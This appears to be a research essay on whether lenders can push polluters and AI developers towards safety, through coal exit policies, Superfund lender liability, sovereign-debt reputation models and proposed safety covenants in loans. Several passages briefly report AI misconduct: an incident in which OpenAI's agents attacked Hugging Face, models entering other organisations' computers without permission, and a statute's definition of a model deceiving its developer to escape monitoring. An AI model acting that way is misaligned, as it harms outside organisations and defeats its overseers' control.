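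Power plants closed sooner when their owners were more exposed. After 2015, a plant whose owner was one standard deviation more exposed was 41% more likely to close in a given year. If 2% of plants would normally close each year, that raises the rate to about 2.8%. At 396 sites in the United States, the European Union and Australia, emissions also fell at the plants that exposed companies kept open, probably because those plants ran less often.

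A draft of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton (a billion tons) of greenhouse gas emissions from coal plants. The estimate didn't subtract emissions from the power stations that replaced those plants, and Green and Vallee thought these emissions could halve the benefit. The abstract of the published version gives a lower estimate of 0.62 gigatons.

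The main objection is that coal may have been declining anyway, and that banks adopted strict policies because their coal customers were already in decline. But Green and Vallee find that the same company, in the same year, borrowed less from banks with strict policies than from its other banks, which a fall in the company's own demand for loans can't explain. Falling borrowing by a bank's coal customers also didn't predict that the bank would adopt a strict policy. However, five banks account for 88% of the weight in the main estimate, so it depends mostly on the customers of a few large lenders.

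Another weakness of the plant data is that they record only the current owner, so they don't show whether an exposed company sold a plant to an owner with friendlier lenders. Duchin and colleagues found that polluting sites don't become cleaner when they change hands. Such sales may be limited in coal, where private, institutional and foreign owners hold only 11% of American generating capacity.

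Other attempts by banks achieved less. Haushalter and colleagues found that banks' policies against mountaintop removal mining had no effect on the mining companies, apparently because the banks didn't follow them. Sastry and colleagues found that banks with broad climate commitments cut their lending to polluters no more than other banks did. Jamet studied 111 banks in 31 countries and describes most of their coal policies as partial and the remaining finance as high. In that study, a bank's policy depended heavily on its home country's energy policy, so some apparent pressure from banks may begin with governments.

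### When costlier money makes polluters dirtier

Investors who want to help the climate often try to lower the cost of capital (the return a company must offer lenders and shareholders) for clean companies and raise it for dirty ones. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) measured how companies' environmental impact changes when their cost of capital rises or falls. They found that raising it made the impact of heavy polluters significantly worse, while lowering it did little to improve the impact of light polluters.

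A likely reason is that expensive financing makes a company less willing to wait for a return. Suppose a cement maker has $100 million to spend. It can repair an old kiln and receive $118 million after one year, or build a cleaner one and receive $200 million after ten years. The table shows what each payoff is worth today.

| Cost of capital | Old kiln | Cleaner kiln | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
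| 5% | $112 million | $123 million | Cleaner kiln |
| 10% | $107 million | $77 million | Old kiln |

A company short of money may also spend less on pollution controls, because this frees up cash immediately and any penalty comes later.

Hartzmark and Shue also think investors reward the wrong improvements, because investors look at percentage cuts in emissions. A brown firm that emits 10 million tons a year and cuts 1% prevents 100,000 tons. A green firm that emits 50,000 tons can't prevent that much even if it stops polluting. Yet they point out that many sustainable funds would still exclude the brown firm after its cut, which gives it little reason to make one.

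The coal study seems to contradict them, since exposed companies' emissions fell. The two findings may be compatible, because the main way to cut a coal plant's emissions is to run it less or close it. A cement maker can instead buy cleaner equipment, and higher borrowing costs may delay that investment. Refusing to lend also differs from charging more. A company that can't borrow may have to shrink, whereas one that pays a higher rate may keep operating and look for faster returns.

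Investors could also favour the best companies in a dirty industry instead of excluding all of them. Edmans and colleagues argue that this can have more impact than a blanket exclusion, because a polluting firm can then get cheaper financing by improving. Some coal policies similarly let power companies borrow to move into cleaner energy. Green and Vallee suggest this is one reason exposed power companies lost less financing than mining companies did.

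Some economists doubt that selling a company's shares changes its cost of capital enough to matter. Berk and van Binsbergen found no effect on targeted companies' cost of capital or investments, because other investors readily buy the shares. If so, share sales are unlikely to make polluting companies much cleaner or much dirtier. Bank loans are harder to replace, since a new bank must first learn about the borrower.

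### Making lenders pay for a borrower's pollution

In 1980, Congress gave lenders a much stronger reason to care about borrowers' pollution when it passed the Superfund law, officially the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act. The law lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a contaminated site and recover the cost from those responsible. An owner can be liable even if it followed every regulation, and a party that caused a small part of the pollution may have to pay for the whole clean-up. The average clean-up cost about $30 million in the mid-1990s.

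A lender with a claim on a factory as collateral could look like its owner. The law therefore exempted anyone who held such a claim mainly to protect a loan and did not participate in managing the site. It didn't define "participate", so courts had to decide what counted. In 1985 a court in Pennsylvania held that lenders were exempt as long as they stayed out of day-to-day operations.

Fleet Factors had lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia that went bankrupt and left toxic waste behind. In *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990), the federal appeals court covering Alabama, Florida and Georgia said that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances that it could influence how the borrower treated hazardous waste, even if it had never used that influence.

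A lender normally can't lose more than it lent, which makes it indifferent to the worst accidents. But a lender that had provided $5 million against a factory could now lose $35 million if the clean-up cost $30 million.

Lenders reacted quickly. Burcat, Shorey and colleagues wrote in *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability* (1991) that in many industries a company could hardly get a loan without paying for an environmental audit. Hooley cites evidence that businesses in environmentally sensitive industries found it harder to borrow from banks. When Fleet's side asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, it warned that banks would become "even more reluctant to lend to many borrowers" (Sive, Paget & Riesel, *Managing Lender Liability*, 2025). The Court declined to hear the case.

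The *Fleet Factors* ruling also gave lenders a reason to avoid learning too much about their borrowers, because inspections and covenants could be evidence that a lender had the capacity to influence the borrower. EPA issued a rule in 1992 to narrow lenders' liability, but another court struck it down, holding that only courts could decide the scope of that liability.

Congress settled the question in 1996 by changing the law so that a lender is no longer liable merely because it could influence a borrower. A lender may write environmental promises into a loan, inspect the site and require a clean-up without losing its protection. It becomes liable if it takes over decisions about hazardous waste or runs the site much as a manager would. Some states may still hold lenders to stricter rules (EPA, 2023). The 1996 law therefore let lenders monitor pollution safely, but it also removed much of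 their financial reason to do so.

### Could lender liability cause more accidents?

*How Liable Should a Lender Be* (Pitchford, 1995) showed that making lenders fully liable can lead to more accidents. A lender that expects to pay for accidents charges more interest. As in Diamond's model, the borrower then has less profit to protect, so it takes less care.

Suppose an owner borrows $10 million for a factory that will bring in $20 million if there is no accident. Taking care lowers the chance of an accident from 10% to 5%. An accident destroys everything the factory earned, bankrupts the company and causes $30 million of damage. Taking care costs the owner effort worth $420,000, and the lender can't see whether the owner does so. The lender competes with others, so it charges just enough to break even. The table starts with a lender that expects the owner to take care.

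| | Lender not liable | Lender liable for all damage |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment the lender needs | $10.53 million | $12.11 million |
| Owner keeps if there is no accident | $9.47 million | $7.89 million |
| Owner's gain from taking care | $474,000 | $395,000 |
| Cost of care | $420,000 | $420,000 |
| Owner's choice | Takes care | Doesn't take care |

Taking care makes the owner five percentage points more likely to keep what is left, so the owner gains 5% of that amount by taking care. A borrower in the right-hand column won't take care, so liability has doubled the chance of an accident. Once the lender realises that the borrower won't take care, it demands $14.44 million, which leaves the owner with even less to protect.

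Pitchford found that partial liability gave the best results in his model. A rule that makes owners put in more of their own money could work equally well, though the lender might then contribute less to the victims' compensation.

Other economists changed the assumptions and reached different answers. *Bargaining power and the impact of lender liability for environmental damages* (Balkenborg, 1997) considers a lender powerful enough to dictate terms. This lender earns more than it needs to break even, so it can afford to leave the borrower a larger profit when no accident happens. Holding both liable is then better for society than holding only the borrower liable. In a 2001 reply, Pitchford accepted that a lender's bargaining power weakens the harmful effect he had found.

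Small accidents can help lenders too. In Pitchford's model every accident bankrupts the company, so the lender gets no early warning and has no chance to penalise the company. In practice a factory may have a minor spill and survive. If the lender can see minor spills, and the same care prevents both small and large ones, the lender can charge more after a minor spill and less after a clean year. This fails if the borrower can hide small spills or prevent them without reducing the risk of a disaster.

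### What happened when lenders stopped paying

The 1996 law changed lenders' risk most in the three states where *Fleet Factors* had applied, so economists could use it to test these theories. In *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, Bellon (2021) compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, before and after the law. If lender liability had been making borrowers careless, pollution should have fallen in the three states once Congress removed that liability.

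Instead, relative to other factories, those in the three states increased pollution at their sites by 13.7% and became 17.54% more likely to break an environmental rule at least once. They also made fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Employment rose by about 2%, while output didn't change significantly, so the factories weren't polluting more simply because they were producing more.

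Bellon found no significant change in pollution from factory chimneys, which the Superfund law didn't cover. A general decline in environmental care, or a local boom, would probably have increased that pollution too. The effect was larger for highly toxic chemicals and at companies that were heavily in debt or close to bankruptcy, where a liable lender would have had most reason to pay attention.

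The study doesn't directly show what lenders did, because Bellon lacked comprehensive data on the companies' loans. He inferred lenders' influence from which companies changed and which kinds of pollution rose. A later version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), adds some evidence on loan terms. Lenders that faced more liability charged more, and they may have used shorter loans to monitor borrowers more closely. The 2026 version reports a 14.7% fall in investment in pollution controls, while the 2021 version reported a 36.64% fall in process-related measures, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

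Higher interest was associated with cleaner factories here, whereas Hartzmark and Shue found that higher financing costs made polluters dirtier. This may be because a lender facing a clean-up bill has a reason to charge careful borrowers less. A factory owner could therefore save money by reducing the risk of contamination, but a polluter can't save money by improving if investors exclude it regardless.

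The result also doesn't prove that unlimited liability is the best rule. Bellon studied what happened when lenders were freed from a risk of liability, and courts hadn't imposed the full cost on every lender before 1996. Partial liability, which Pitchford favoured, might have done as well with less disruption to lending. The study covered existing factories, so it leaves out businesses that never opened because banks were afraid to finance them.

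### Why some attempts worked

Lenders changed borrowers' behaviour most clearly when they could see whether a company met the standard. A bank can easily tell whether a power plant burns coal, and Barclays could check a company's accounts for the share of its revenue that came from coal. Banks that made broad climate promises had no such standard to enforce. Being able to check compliance wasn't enough for mountaintop removal mining, though, where banks had a clear rule and apparently ignored it.

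Pressure from financiers also worked only when borrowers had few other sources of funding. That was true of coal companies once the banks that provided most of their debt had adopted coal policies, but not of the businesses targeted by Operation Choke Point. The owners of the Dakota Access pipeline already had their loan agreement, so other lenders could replace the banks that left without reducing the project's funding.

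When the law imposes a cost on lenders, borrowers can't avoid a standard as easily by switching lenders. Under *Fleet Factors*, another bank in the same region that took the factory as collateral would have faced the same possible bill, so it had the same reason to ask about toxic waste. Banks didn't need to agree on a standard or trust one another to follow it. A borrower could still turn to lenders who took no collateral, but those lenders would normally charge more.

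Public pressure also gives banks a reason to set such standards, but a less dependable one. Green and Vallee found that larger banks and those with better environmental and social ratings adopted stricter coal policies, while the size of a bank's coal business made little difference, which is consistent with banks protecting their reputations. The financial penalty for ignoring such pressure looks small. Fatmy, de Moraes and colleagues (2026) found that, among the world's 60 largest banks from 2016 to 2024, those with one standard deviation more fossil-fuel lending had a market valuation about 0.4% lower and slightly higher profits. Other differences between the banks could explain the lower valuation.

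Coal and Superfund each had several helpful conditions at once, so we can't tell from these two cases which condition mattered most. Lenders also had reason to fear a Superfund bill only because an agency could find the contamination, clean it up and calculate the cost.

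## Which conditions for reputation hold in AI financing?

No law like Superfund makes lenders pay for AI accidents, so much of their influence depends on developers' wish to borrow again. That wish restrains a company only under certain conditions, seven of which follow from the models and markets described earlier and from economists' long debate about why governments repay their debts. Economists worked out these conditions to explain repayment. For reputation to make AI safer, the conditions must also hold when a company pays its debts on time but fails on safety.

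### Needing another loan

A company's reputation with lenders matters to it only if it expects to borrow again, as neoclouds clearly do. CoreWeave, for example, spends far more on capital projects than its operations bring in, and it has large debts due in 2027.

For hyperscalers, the condition holds only partly, because they could still build from their own cash, though more slowly.

Among frontier developers, OpenAI has to keep raising money to cover its losses. Whether Anthropic has to is debatable. Its commitments to purchases and leases are almost four times the cash it had after its listing, which suggests that it will need to borrow. But if its revenue keeps growing as fast as it did in 2026, sales could cover most of these commitments. Anthropic will probably want more loans eventually, but for some time it could displease lenders without much harm to itself.

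The number of loans matters as well as their size. In Diamond's model, even a patient borrower gambles on its last few loans. A developer that pays for its computing through a few very large deals therefore has fewer occasions to suffer for a bad reputation than one that borrows every month. Two deals in 2026, for example, provided $97.5 billion for Anthropic's chips.

### Visible conduct

Lenders can see whether a borrower pays, and a company with listed shares or bonds usually has to publish its accounts. But lenders can see little of how a developer tests its models or protects them from theft.

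Serious failures become public, which is the best argument that lenders see enough to judge developers. For example, anyone considering investing in OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 could read about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But such failures are rare, so their absence is only weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and that a careless developer has a 20% chance of a serious public incident each year, compared with 10% for a careful one. After one year without an incident, the chance that a developer is careless falls only from 50% to 47%. After five such years, it is still 36%.

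An incident is more informative, since it raises the chance to 67%. But a lender that only counted incidents might favour the wrong company, because a developer that searches hard for failures and publishes them will have a longer list than one that doesn't look.

The condition therefore partly holds for frontier developers and for the hyperscalers that train their own models. It fails for neoclouds because the conduct that matters is their customers', and a neocloud's lenders can see even less of that conduct.

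### A shared record

A borrower that has behaved badly towards one lender can go to another that hasn't heard about it. Hyperscalers can't easily do this, because they sell public bonds whose prices and defaults everyone can see. Frontier developers and neoclouds rely more on private loans. If a company breaks a promise in a confidential loan agreement and the lender takes no action, other lenders may never find out.

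The firms that arrange loans may help to spread the information. Between 1869 and 1914, British merchant banks that sold governments' bonds monitored and influenced those governments to protect their own reputations. *Bad News Bankers* (Indarte, 2021) found that when a government defaulted, other governments' bonds moved with the defaulter's bonds six times as much if the same bank had sold both. Investors apparently took a default as bad news about the bank's judgement.

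In AI too, a few firms arrange much of the debt. Morgan Stanley assembled the debt for Meta's Hyperion campus and is helping to finance Anthropic's chips, while Apollo has arranged chip deals for both Anthropic and SpaceX. If investors judged these firms by their earlier deals, the firms would have good reason to examine each borrower. But investors could then penalize a careful borrower for a careless one that used the same arranger, which would reduce the reward for being careful.

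Even well-informed lenders may not act together. Each must guess how long the others will keep refusing to lend to a defaulter, a problem that Bulow and Rogoff's *Sovereign Debt* (1988) identifies in reputation models with many lenders. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) describes how the Dart family, which had bought $1.4 billion of defaulted Brazilian debt at a large discount, refused a settlement in 1993 that every other creditor accepted. The family sued and did much better than the creditors who settled.

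Lenders to companies have less freedom to do this, because insolvency law makes them cooperate, as Oxford Law Blogs' *The Duty of Creditors to Cooperate in Sovereign Debt Workouts* (2022) notes. But that law takes effect only when a company can't pay its debts. Nothing obliges lenders to act together against a developer that is solvent but dangerous, and they have no shared list of safety failures like the public list of defaults in Diamond's model.

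### Nowhere else to turn

A refusal to lend hurts a borrower only if the borrower can't manage without lenders. In the early 1980s, the economists Eaton and Gersovitz argued that governments repay because they want to be able to borrow again when times are bad. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) replied in *Sovereign Debt* that a reputation for repayment can't by itself support lending to a small country.

In their argument, lenders have no legal power over the country and can only refuse it new loans. The country can still put money in a foreign bank or buy insurance against bad years, because an insurer paid in advance takes no risk that the country will fail to pay. At some point, the country will do better by defaulting and using the money it owed to insure itself.

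A simpler version in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* shows how this works. Suppose a government can start a project every other year that costs $100 million and returns $130 million a year later. If it borrows for each project at 5% interest, it repays $105 million and keeps $25 million each time.

If the government defaults after the first project, it can deposit $95.2 million of the $130 million abroad and keep $34.8 million. Within a year the deposit grows to $100 million, which pays for the next project. By repeating this, the government never needs a lender again, and it keeps almost $10 million more from each project than if it had gone on borrowing. Lenders can foresee this, so they don't make the first loan.

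Bulow and Rogoff concluded that loans to such countries depend on creditors' legal rights, such as the ability to seize assets abroad or obstruct trade. They accepted that a borrower might lose something by leaving its current lenders, but argued that reputation could then support debt only up to the cost of switching to new ones.

A company can't default and keep the money because, as Panizza and colleagues explain, its creditors would sue, and a court could make it hand over assets or shut it down. The argument therefore explains little about why AI companies repay, but it applies much better to safety. If lenders avoid a developer because it is dangerous, but it pays its debts on time, it legally keeps all its cash and can use that money to build without them.

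### Replies to Bulow and Rogoff

One group of replies is based on doubts that a defaulter can save safely. Kehoe and Cole (1994), in *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt*, showed that the effect of reputation depends on whether bankers can default on what they owe a government. A government that can't trust a bank with its deposits has more reason to stay on good terms with its lenders. That incentive is weak in AI financing, because a developer can safely keep its money in a bank or government bonds.

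Another reply is that lenders may have a reason to punish a defaulter together. Panizza and colleagues describe a model by the economist Mark Wright in which banks lend in syndicates and earn more than they would in a fully competitive market. A bank that deals with a defaulter loses its place in later syndicates. Suppose a bank would earn $3 million a year from syndicates forever, which is worth $60 million today at 5% interest. It would turn down a one-off $20 million profit from lending to a borrower that the other banks had shut out. If competition had reduced its syndicate profits to nothing, it would have no reason to refuse.

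Some AI loans are too big for any bank to make alone, so if a syndicate refused to lend, a member that lent anyway could replace only a small part of the loan. But banks are only one source of money, and borrowers such as CoreWeave have already turned to others. The banks Wright describes also punish defaults, which cost banks money. Members of a syndicate might be able to jointly refuse to lend to an unsafe developer, but they would first need a reason to do so.

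Panizza and colleagues also describe a third reply, a model by Amador in which some governments never save enough to do without credit. A government that expects to lose power spends what it has now, but it hopes to return and wants to be able to borrow when it does. OpenAI and many neoclouds are in a similar position, since they spend what they raise on computing. Hyperscalers, and Anthropic since its listing, look more like the saver in Bulow and Rogoff's argument.

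Lenders may also charge a defaulter more instead of shutting it out. In Amador and Phelan's *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (2018), lenders don't know whether a government is unable to default or will default when that benefits it. A government that has just defaulted can borrow again at once, but only a little and at a high rate. Its terms improve the longer it goes without another default. Treating unsafe AI developers this way would barely affect the most profitable companies, because higher rates have done little to slow their purchases.

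Historical evidence that governments repay to protect their reputations is mixed. In *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, Eberhardt (2021) tested rival explanations on up to 114 developing countries from 1970 to 2015. Reputation and the spread of crises from other countries predicted defaults best, while the evidence for threats of punishment was weaker. Eberhardt also cites an estimate by Catão and Mano that modern defaulters pay about 3.5 percentage points more to borrow in their first years back in the market. But a country with a bad record may default again because its underlying problems never went away, so the link between past and future defaults doesn't prove that other countries repay to protect their reputations. Panizza and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found only limited support for the idea that governments repay because they fear losing access to credit.

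The condition therefore fails for hyperscalers. It partly holds for neoclouds, which can replace only some of their lenders. It also partly holds for frontier developers, though OpenAI depends on outside money much more than Anthropic does.

### A future worth protecting

In Diamond's model, a borrower chooses safe projects only if it values its future access to credit enough, and a borrower that doesn't expect to stay in business long will value it less.

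*Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt* (Cole, Dow and English, 1989) builds this into a model of governments. Each government cares only about what happens while it is in power, so its effective discount factor is its ordinary one multiplied by its chance of surviving to the next period. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.95, a government with a 90% chance of survival has an effective factor of about 0.86, and one with a 70% chance has about 0.67. The threshold for playing safe in the earlier constant-rate example was 0.75, so the first government would play safe and the second would gamble. If all borrowers are too short-sighted to play safe, lenders do not lend to any of them.

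An AI developer can have a short horizon without expecting to fail. Suppose it believes that one company will soon gain a decisive lead. If it wins, investors will offer it money whatever its record, and if it loses, it may go bankrupt or be bought, so its current reputation with lenders will stop mattering once the race is decided. On the figures above, a developer with a discount factor of 0.95 starts to gamble if it sees more than a 21% chance each year that the race will end, which implies an average wait of less than about five years.

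Fear of being overtaken makes this worse because it raises the reward for taking a risk now. If the gamble's extra profit doubles from 6 to 12 cents per dollar, a yearly chance of 10% is enough.

The opposing argument is that winning would make credit more valuable, because a developer with the best models would want far more computing power to serve its customers, and a good record would let it borrow more cheaply. Anthropic also has plans that extend well beyond five years, including its ten-year agreement with Amazon. Its shareholders paid a price that makes sense only if it earns large profits far into the future.

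But long contracts are weak evidence of patience. A company staking everything on winning early would sign them too, because its creditors would bear much of the loss if it failed. Developers' real expectations are hard to observe, so it seems fairest to say the condition partly holds for them. It holds more clearly for hyperscalers, which have profitable businesses to protect even if a rival builds the best model.

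For neoclouds, this depends on their financial health. In October 2026, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a 19% yearly chance of default. Taken at face value, that would reduce a discount factor of 0.95 to 0.77, barely above the dividing line. The calculation shows how financial trouble can weaken a borrower's reasons to be careful just when lenders are most worried about it. It doesn't show how CoreWeave will behave, because the dividing line comes from invented figures and rises with interest rates.

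Cole and colleagues also show that a new government can prove it takes a longer view by repaying part of its predecessor's defaulted debt, which a short-sighted government wouldn't think worth the cost. An AI developer might send a similar signal after an accident by pausing work at its own expense, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. The signal is convincing only if a careless developer would find the same pause too expensive. OpenAI also needed time to fix its security, so a careless developer might have paused too.

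### Guarantees and the borrower's own record

When a loan is guaranteed, lenders care less about the borrower's record, just as they care less about safety, so they have little reason to offer a more reliable borrower a lower rate.

If the supplier that gives the guarantee charged each borrower according to its record, the borrower would still have a reason to protect that record, and the supplier would judge borrowers instead of the lenders. Broadcom could do this for Anthropic, but it also wants to sell chips, so it may accept a borrower that an independent lender would turn away.

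Frontier developers have started to rely somewhat less on such support. Broadcom backed a smaller share of Anthropic's October chip deal than of the June one. The condition now holds partly for frontier developers, as it does for neoclouds. CoreWeave sold unsecured bonds on its own promise to repay, but its cheapest loans depend on Meta's payments, and lenders to Fluidstack's sites rely heavily on Google. The condition holds for hyperscalers, which borrow mainly on their own credit.

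### When distrust spreads

Another reply to Bulow and Rogoff, in Cole and Kehoe's *Models of Sovereign Debt* (1997), bears directly on safety. In the paper, a government has a partial reputation if its conduct in one matter affects trust only in that matter. It has a general reputation if people who see it break one kind of promise also stop trusting its other promises.

Cole and Kehoe agree that a partial reputation can't support lending to a government that can save abroad. Adding a second group of bankers doesn't help, because defaulting on both groups doubles the government's gain as well as its loss. Reputation can support lending only if default also puts at risk a relationship that stays valuable to the government.

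Suppose a government owes $105 million to bankers and $90 million in wages to workers on a project that returns $130 million a year. If it cheats either group, neither will ever deal with it again, so it might as well cheat both and save $195 million. But it would lose the project's $40 million yearly profit. At 5% interest, that profit is worth $800 million if the project lasts forever, so the government keeps its promises. If the project has only four years left, the profit is worth $142 million, so the government defaults.

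For this to work, workers must care how the government treats bankers. In the simplest version of the model, they may or may not. Cole and Kehoe get a definite result by adding a small chance that the government is honest by nature and hates to break any contract. Breaking a promise to one group then proves to everyone that the government isn't of this honest type.

They suggest that something similar happened in Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on foreign debt to 10% of exports and revoked foreign oil companies' contracts. Investors moved money out of the country faster, and in 1987 he announced a plan to nationalise banks and insurers. The example can't show that the limit on debt payments alone frightened investors, because García revoked the oil contracts at the same time.

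Whether a safety failure makes lenders doubt repayment similarly depends on what it reveals about the developer. An accident may be a sign of poor management, which could also lead to missed payments. A broken public promise about safety is closer to Cole and Kehoe's case, because it suggests the developer might also break its promises to lenders when keeping them becomes expensive. A developer that hides risks from the public may also hide them from its creditors.

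However, lenders don't need a company to be honest if a court will make it pay. They may even take carelessness as a sign that a developer will release products quickly and earn more. Investors' behaviour in 2026 fits this view better. OpenAI's valuation rose despite the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic raised money in the same month that it weakened its commitment to pause. Meta agreed to a costly settlement over children's safety, yet it paid only modestly more on its recent debt. Other news also affected each case, so investors may have counted safety concerns against the companies, but not enough to outweigh expected profits.

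Distrust of an AI developer could still affect its lenders through customers and employees. Panizza and colleagues found more support for theories in which default does a government serious damage at home than for theories in which it loses access to credit. An AI developer might suffer similar damage if a safety failure drove away customers or employees. It would lose revenue or skilled staff, which would give lenders an ordinary financial reason to worry. Neoclouds are less exposed, because customers would blame the developer that trained the model rather than the company that owns the chips.

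### The verdicts together

In the table, the rows on visibility and distrust concern safety. The others concern borrowing in general.

| Condition | Frontier developers | Hyperscalers | Neoclouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must return for more money | Partly: OpenAI soon, Anthropic later | Partly | Holds |
| Lenders see safety conduct | Partly: public incidents only | Partly: public incidents only | Fails |
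| Lenders share the record | Partly | Holds | Partly |
| Lacks good alternatives | Partly: OpenAI more than Anthropic | Fails | Partly |
| Has a future worth protecting | Partly, but disputed | Holds | Partly, less so in distress |
| Borrows on its own record | Partly, and increasingly | Holds | Partly |
| A safety failure lowers trust in repayment | Fails so far | Fails so far | Fails |

Some of these conditions conflict. Hyperscalers have the most valuable reputations because they are so profitable, but their profits also let them build without lenders. A fall in profits would make them more dependent on credit and give them less to lose. CoreWeave was an extreme case in October. It needed lenders badly, its future was in doubt, and it had no control over how its customers trained their models.

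## What could a loan agreement require of an AI developer?

Lenders could encourage a developer to be careful by writing the conduct they expect into the loan agreement and attaching a penalty. They already use similar terms for the quality of computing services. *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance on financing AI chips, describes lenders who monitor a service through live data and can stop funding further purchases or demand early repayment if its performance drops too far. They monitor performance because customers may have the right not to pay for a poor service. The briefing mentions no terms about the safety of AI models. *The Lucrative AI Debt Market* (2025), from the law firm Sidley, advises lenders to adapt their covenants to AI companies, but its advice concerns volatile revenue and assets that are hard to value.

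The table lists four tools, from mildest to most forceful. Lenders already use all four, but the versions that address AI safety are only proposals. No AI loan is publicly known to contain one.

| Tool | Existing use | Proposed safety version | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Accounts, rent, service performance | Report serious incidents within 72 hours | The organisation harmed, or an auditor |
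| Change in interest rate | Credit ratings, environmental targets | Pay more after an audit finds a serious breach | An auditor |
| Condition for releasing money | Delivery of equipment | Show a clean, recent audit before each release | An auditor |
| Event of default | Missed payments, broken covenants | Fix a serious breach of the published safety framework by a deadline | An auditor |

### Reporting incidents

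A promise to "report safety problems promptly" would be hard to enforce, because the lender and the developer could disagree about what counts as a problem and what counts as prompt. Lenders could borrow a definition and a deadline from Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect in January 2027. The act requires a frontier developer to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. California allows 15 days (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

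The Illinois definition is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries, so it might not have qualified.

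A loan agreement could use a broader definition, such as any time a model enters another organisation's computers without permission. That organisation may notice the intrusion itself, so staying silent would be risky for the developer.

Lenders would need to receive incident reports directly, because Illinois exempts the reports from public-records requests. The state's yearly summary, due starting in 2029, will combine incidents without naming developers.

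### Raising the interest rate

In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets environmental or social targets, but the borrower can spend the money on anything. The *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025), a voluntary standard written by financial institutions, call for targets that are material, ambitious and externally verified. Guidance from the LMA, a trade body for the loan market, adds that borrowers should improve beyond "business as usual". *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counted 1,831 of these loans between 2016 and 2021, worth $989 billion in total.

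The penalties for missing sustainability goals are usually small. The packaging company Crown Holdings agreed in 2019 to an interest rate change of 2.5 basis points for each step in its sustainability rating. By comparison, the computer maker HP agreed to pay 12.5 basis points more if its credit rating fell one notch. Bloomberg's *Wall Street's ESG Loans Charge Corporate America Little for Missed Goals* examined 77 loans and found that about 40% of the borrowers faced a penalty of five basis points. In European loans to heavily indebted companies in 2022, the total adjustment was typically 7.5 to 10 basis points in either direction, according to Reorg (2023).

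Kim and colleagues found that borrowers' scores for environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct didn't improve after they took out sustainability-linked loans. About 37% of the loans had no published, measurable target, and those borrowers' scores got worse. These borrowers also drew less on their credit lines, and a company that borrows nothing pays no penalty for missing a target. The loans cost up to 18 basis points more than similar ordinary loans, mostly because of fees, and many borrowers couldn't save that much by meeting their targets. Kim and colleagues conclude that some companies paid to certify good conduct they had already achieved, and others paid for a green label.

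*Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2023) found a similar pattern in credit risk. These borrowers defaulted less often, but mainly because banks had picked safer companies. Du and colleagues also cite a study by Dursun-de Neef, Ongena and Tsonkova in which European borrowers' ESG scores did improve. But this lending has declined since 2021, and GlobalCapital's *How sustainability-linked loans went wrong* describes criticism of unambitious targets and tiny changes in interest rates.

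A safety-linked AI loan could have a larger penalty than the five basis points that Bloomberg found. On a $10 billion loan, a 25-basis-point increase in the interest rate would cost the developer $25 million a year, but Anthropic took in that much in sales in a little over three hours in the third quarter of 2026. If meeting the target required the $200 million a year of extra testing in the earlier loan example, a developer that cared only about cost would skip the testing and pay the penalty unless the increase exceeded 200 basis points.

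Another awkward feature, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out, is that lenders earn more when the borrower misses its target. An AI loan could avoid this by sending the extra interest to an independent fund for safety research.

### Withholding the next release of money

Lenders who pay for chips in stages, as with Anthropic's June 2026 loan, could require both delivery of the equipment and a clean safety audit before each payment. Withholding one of that loan's roughly 16 payments would delay about $2.2 billion of chips.

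The cost of the delay depends on how profitable the chips are. In the earlier example, $8 billion of chips earned their owner about $500 million a year after running costs and loan payments. At the same rate of profit, $2.2 billion of chips would earn the developer about $135 million a year, so a three-month delay would cost it about $34 million. An extra 25 basis points of interest on the same chips for three months would cost about $1.3 million. The delay would cost 25 times as much, assuming the developer never recovers those three months of profit. That assumption is reasonable if newer chips will make the delayed ones obsolete on the same date regardless of when the delayed ones arrive.

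If the profit from the chips doubled, the delay would cost twice as much, but the extra interest would still be $1.3 million. Conditions on quantity therefore have the most force on developers with very profitable uses for more computing, who are the least affected by higher interest. To get the withheld chips, a developer must fix the problem or find money elsewhere.

Anthropic could easily find another $2.2 billion, which is less than 1% of the cash it had after its listing, but a neocloud in CoreWeave's position could not do so easily. Lenders could put more pressure on a rich developer by stopping all the remaining releases of the loan at once. Broadcom, which sells the chips, would probably object because it would be left with racks it had built for a customer whose lenders wouldn't pay.

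### Declaring a default

An event of default is a breach that lets lenders demand immediate repayment of the whole loan. Lenders could make it an event of default for a developer to deceive its auditor, or to fail to fix a serious breach within, say, 90 days.

The right to demand repayment after a breach is the most powerful term, but lenders would seldom gain by using it. Suppose that demanding $10 billion back has a 10% chance of bankrupting the developer, and that lenders would then lose 40% of the loan. Their expected loss is $400 million. In the earlier example, halving the chance of an AI incident saved them only $20 million a year. They would do better to waive the breach, perhaps for a fee, and the term does little to deter a developer that expects a waiver. Banks that follow the Equator Principles have the same incentive to waive breaches.

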